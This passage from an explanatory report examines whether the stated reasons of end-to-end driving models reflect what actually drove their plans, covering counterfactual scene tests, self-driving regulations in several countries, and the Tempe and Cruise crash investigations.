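A developer may still want to argue that the car acts for the right reasons, because no test programme can include every street. If the car yields at a thousand crossings because it responds to pedestrians, it should also yield at a crossing it has never seen. If it yielded because the car in front slowed down, it may fail the first time the road ahead is empty. With invented figures, the argument might look like this:

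- Claim: in daylight and below 40 km/h, the car yields at marked crossings because of the pedestrian.
- First piece of evidence: in 98 percent of scenes where someone is crossing, the text mentions a pedestrian, according to labels from a separate source.
- Second piece of evidence: when the text is "slowing for the pedestrian", the planned speed falls in 97 percent of cases.
- Gap: both figures could be just as high if the car slowed for the vehicle ahead, for a red light, or because it was already slowing.

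More text of the same kind wouldn't close the gap, even if both figures rose to 100 percent. The developer would have to change the scenes and see how the plan responds:

1. Erase the pedestrian, keep the ego history and everything else the same, and check that the car no longer plans to yield.
2. Add a pedestrian to scenes where the car is travelling at a steady speed, and check that it plans to brake.
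3. Remove the vehicle ahead, change the light to green or supply a history of steady speed, leave the pedestrian in place, and check that the car still yields.

The developer would need to rewrite the text only if they also claimed that the text controls the plan. Each test would need about 300 scenes without a wrong response to show with 95 percent confidence that the plan responds wrongly in fewer than 1 in 100 such scenes. The scenes would have to represent the streets where the car will drive, and the developer would have to repeat the tests for every new version of the model. Manalu and colleagues came closest to the first test with their erasures, which covered 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, but they didn't report how often the plan changed.

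If the car passed all three tests, the changes in its plans would be the evidence for the claim, and the developer could remove the two figures about the text without weakening the argument much. The stated reason would have helped mainly by suggesting which object to erase first. If the car failed, the developer would have to drop the claim about reasons and rely on measured failure rates and the independent checker.

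## What do regulators and crash investigators ask for, and would stated reasons meet it?

A developer's safety case goes to a government authority, and if the car crashes, its records go to an investigator. As of late 2026, the main laws on self-driving cars require companies to record driving data or report crashes, and some also require a safety case. None of the laws described here requires the car to give a reason for each manoeuvre.

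### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, by AFP, explains that the forum voted twice on the same requirements because countries belong to two agreements. For members of the 1958 agreement, including the EU and Japan, the requirements form UN Regulation No. 185, and members recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which makes the requirements a template that each country can choose whether to adopt.

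Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), it was expected to take effect within about a month of the vote, but an official United Nations notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

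The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. Authorities review the safety case, and Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft let them require demonstrations, audits or additional testing. If a manufacturer claimed its car yields because of pedestrians, an authority with that power could ask for a test in which the pedestrian is erased from the images.

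Cars must also carry a data recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, explains that the recorder shows whether the automated driving system (ADS) or a person was in control. After a trigger such as a collision, it saves more detailed data to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", neither of which is about why the system responded as it did. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the drafting group accepted a correction in spring 2026 that made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

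In one proposed amendment, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety group want the system to tell the user why if it starts handing control to a person and then cancels the handover. A fixed message such as "driver not ready" would be enough. The rule that cancelled the handover can trigger the message directly, so the message would be faithful without a language model.

Regulators know that end-to-end systems make investigation harder. In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan lists problems with these systems, including limited visibility into decisions, trouble reproducing behaviour and difficulty finding the root cause of accidents. Japan proposes that regulators agree on the problems before considering specific requirements. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver its amendments, and its mandate calls for rules that are performance-based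 and technology-neutral. Requiring that the cause of a failure can be found would fit that mandate better than requiring the system to explain its decisions in words.

### Europe and Britain

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Its introduction calls for manufacturer documents showing that the system is "free of unreasonable safety risks". The regulation also requires the vehicle to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and collisions, but it doesn't require a reason for each one.

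Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions made with AI, such as those about jobs or credit, but the right doesn't cover a car's manoeuvres. Article 2 exempts AI in products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act. Instead, lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including logging and transparency, into account when they write future vehicle rules.

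In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government can make collecting and sharing information a condition of authorisation. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

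The part of the Act most relevant to stated reasons may be its criminal offence of giving the authorities false or misleading safety information, or withholding it. A more serious offence applies if someone dies or is badly hurt. A company that submitted "slowing for the pedestrian" as the proven cause of braking, without having tested it, could face prosecution under these sections. Submitting the same text as unverified model output would carry much less legal risk.

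### The United States and China

As of May 2026, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for public comments on the draft global rules in January. A country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start the process of adopting the rules or explain in writing why it can't, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data recording, and is taking comments until July 2027.

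NHTSA's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving systems within five days. The form includes a written narrative supplied by the company. California's Vehicle Code also requires a separate mechanism that stores sensor data from "at least 30 seconds before a collision", and manufacturers must keep this data for three years.

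China published its first mandatory standard for autonomous driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person (Level 3) and cars that don't need a person to take over within their operating conditions (Level 4). GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. The standard requires safety measures throughout the product's life and simulation, field and road tests, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The February draft also required a "black box" recorder that meets a separate mandatory standard, according to *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

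In November 2026, Chinese standards officials opened consultations on six guidance documents, including one on developing end-to-end models and another on testing them, according to Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. The documents could eventually address stated reasons, but they are drafts and would not be mandatory.

| Rules | Position in late 2026 | Recorded data | Explanation of driving decisions |
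|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved, not yet in force | Required | No general requirement in the published summaries |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force | Required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Applies to vehicles mainly through future vehicle rules | Logging to be taken into account | Right to explanation doesn't apply |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Passed, full system planned for 2027 | Can be a condition of authorisation | Not required |
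| US federal rules | Crash reporting, no specific safety rule | Crash reports | Company writes a narrative |
| California | In force | 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision | Not required |
| China, GB 44721-2026 | Published, applies from July 2027 | Recorder required in the February draft | None in the published summaries |

### A voluntary standard that asks why

IEEE 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask the system why it has just done something, and at the next level, what it would do in a different situation.

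The standard defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, so a driving VLA wouldn't necessarily meet the first of these levels by displaying its reasoning text. A sentence that resembles an onlooker's explanation would qualify only if the developer had shown that the cause it named was real. The second level suggests a way to check this. If the car answers "I would keep going if the pedestrian weren't there", a tester can erase the pedestrian and compare the resulting plan with the answer.

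### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 20 m/s (44 mph) with a safety operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had detected:

| Time before impact | How the system classified her | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|
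| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other object | Not in the car's path |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 3.9 to 2.7 s | Switched between vehicle and other object | Not in the car's path |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Not in the car's path |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software first detected the pedestrian about 110 metres before the collision. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car could have stopped in about 39 metres. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

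When the system finally recognised the danger, another rule delayed its response by one second. Uber's engineers had added the delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the system only sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

Uber's software didn't generate explanations, but its classification log recorded the object changing from "vehicle" to "other object" and back. If the software had also produced a sentence for every plan, a search of those sentences would have found the same changes and pointed engineers towards the fault, though in a less exact form than the log.

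A sentence could also have hidden the fault. Suppose the only text in the log, generated as the car began to slow, was "slowing for a pedestrian crossing with a bicycle". It would have described the road correctly and matched the car's motion, but it would also have suggested that the system had recognised a pedestrian, which it never did. With 1.2 seconds left, "braking for a bicycle" might have accurately described the planned action, even though the one-second delay kept the car from braking.

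The rule about discarded positions and the one-second delay were part of the software's design. If a network had been trained on descriptions of traffic, nothing in that training would have led it to mention either. The car's explanations also could not have covered everything the NTSB blamed. The board gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of its operators. It needed video from inside the car and evidence about the company to reach those findings.

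### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 m/s (7.7 mph).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical review by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent traced the second movement to the car's collision detection, which had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. This made the car pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the system didn't keep track of her.

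A text output connected to the collision detector might have been useful here. "Pulling over after a side collision" would have misdescribed the crash, but it would have accurately reported how the software classified it and so shown engineers the error. A network trained on onlookers' explanations might instead have generated "pulling over to clear the lane after a collision", which sounds responsible but omits the person under the car.

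An incomplete account can mislead regulators even when a recording exists. After the crash, Cruise's early public statement said its car had braked hard to reduce the impact, but left out the pullover. In meetings with regulators, Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself", according to the Quinn Emanuel report, but connection problems interfered with the playback and nobody pointed out the dragging. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000.

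The missing detail could have appeared in a short log entry such as "vehicle moved again after collision". Software can generate that entry from the wheel speeds without claiming why the car moved. A reviewer would be less likely to overlook the entry than a few seconds at the end of a video.

### A logged reason in court

Lawyers can't use the NTSB's reports as evidence in US lawsuits for damages, so they have to rely on the underlying records and their own experts. A stated reason in those records could matter to either side. If the text was "the road is clear" while a pedestrian stood in front of the car, her lawyer could cite it to show that the car failed to detect her, and if it was "slowing for the pedestrian", the company could cite it to show that the car responded properly. Both arguments assume that the text reflects what the planner used.

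Courts are likely to treat such a sentence as a machine's output rather than a confession, because a driving model isn't an employee who can speak for the company, and US evidence rules define hearsay in terms of statements made by a person. They are then likely to ask whether the machine produces accurate results. Answering that would require the kind of tests described in earlier sections, on the same version of the model. But if the company copies the sentence into its crash report, it becomes the company's own statement, and the company may have to defend it.

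In August 2025, a US judicial committee published a proposed evidence rule, Rule 707, for public comment. It would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability standard for expert witnesses when no expert presents it. Under that standard, a manufacturer would have trouble using a car's stated reason, such as "slowing for the pedestrian", to prove why the car slowed if the manufacturer had only tested such explanations by comparing them with reference sentences.

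The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and, where appropriate, to present it in a form that is easy to understand. A log of the car's stated reasons would be much easier to present this way than millions of sensor values, so a court could receive the log even though it is the least reliable part of the record. Giving the court both the log and the sensor data, with an expert to explain how they relate, would reduce that risk.

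Marketing raises a similar problem before any crash. When a company advertises that its car explains its decisions, buyers will reasonably assume the explanations are true. NVIDIA made this kind of claim, though to developers, when it said Alpamayo's text shows "the logic behind each decision." Consumer law in many countries prohibits misleading claims, and a company that had tested only whether passengers liked the explanations would have little evidence that they were true.

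### Why the text is still worth keeping

The text takes up very little storage. A 40-token reason is about 160 bytes, so a car that generated ten per second for eight hours would produce about 46 megabytes. Uncompressed images from six cameras, at ten frames per second and the small size that Alpamayo-R1 uses, take up about 316 megabytes in 14 seconds.

The text can also help investigators find events that other measures miss. The European Commission tested warning measures based on the car's motion, using recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. This simple measurement already works well, so text would have to add something to it. Text might help when a car slows on an empty road for an imaginary speed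 bump, because there is no vehicle ahead to measure.

Mandatory storage is harder to justify. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of discussions about vehicle data, Japan has argued that regulators shouldn't add requirements just because more data is available. Companies may also stop generating text for fear that lawyers will quote strange sentences out of context. Regulators could reduce that incentive by treating the text as unverified model output. If a company uses the text in its defence, regulators should still require it to hand over all the text from the relevant period, so that it can't select only the sentences that help its case.

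### What a reviewer should request

For a crash at the crossing, the sentence "slowing for the pedestrian" would be enough to suggest a first hypothesis. To test it, an investigator would need:

- the exact model version and settings, including the trained weights
- the inputs the model received: images, other sensor data, ego history and route instructions
- the complete text, with the time of each token and a note of any moments when the model generated none
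- the trajectory, including any alternatives the system rejected
- the controller's command, any override by a safety layer, and the car's measured motion
- the random numbers or seed used for the text and the trajectory
- a way to rerun the model with changed inputs

The investigator would first rerun the model without changes. If the rerun didn't reproduce the original trajectory, the setup would be missing something, and no later comparison would be reliable. If it did, the investigator could change the scene, the ego history and the text in turn, as in the tests described earlier.

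Current crash recorders may not save enough data to rerun an end-to-end driving model. SAE's *Best Practice for Data Collection for Automated Driving System Dedicated Vehicles* recommends 39 data elements to show what the system detected and did. These help investigators reconstruct a crash, but rerunning the model requires the original images as well as a record of detected objects.

The UN recorder's seven seconds of images before a collision would have covered the whole sequence of classifications in Tempe. But an image that a person can understand is often too small or too compressed to reproduce a model's output. *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo, 2026) reports that regulators were still debating the resolution in June 2026 and that the recorder will probably store mainly camera images. If the car also used radar or laser sensors, rerunning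 the model on those images alone would leave out part of its input.

Manufacturers therefore need to keep the full inputs for serious crashes, even if the mandatory recorder stores less. Investigators could use the model without taking it away by sending changed scenes to a secure computer at the manufacturer or an independent laboratory, which would protect trade secrets. An outside engineer would have to confirm that the computer was running the same software as the car.

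Keeping old versions of the driving model may be the hardest part. The NTSB took about 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash, and a company may update its model many times in that period. A paper from the UN discussions, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI instead, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. Even if regulators accept that approach, investigators will need the version that was driving, because a later version may give the same explanation for braking but brake for different reasons.
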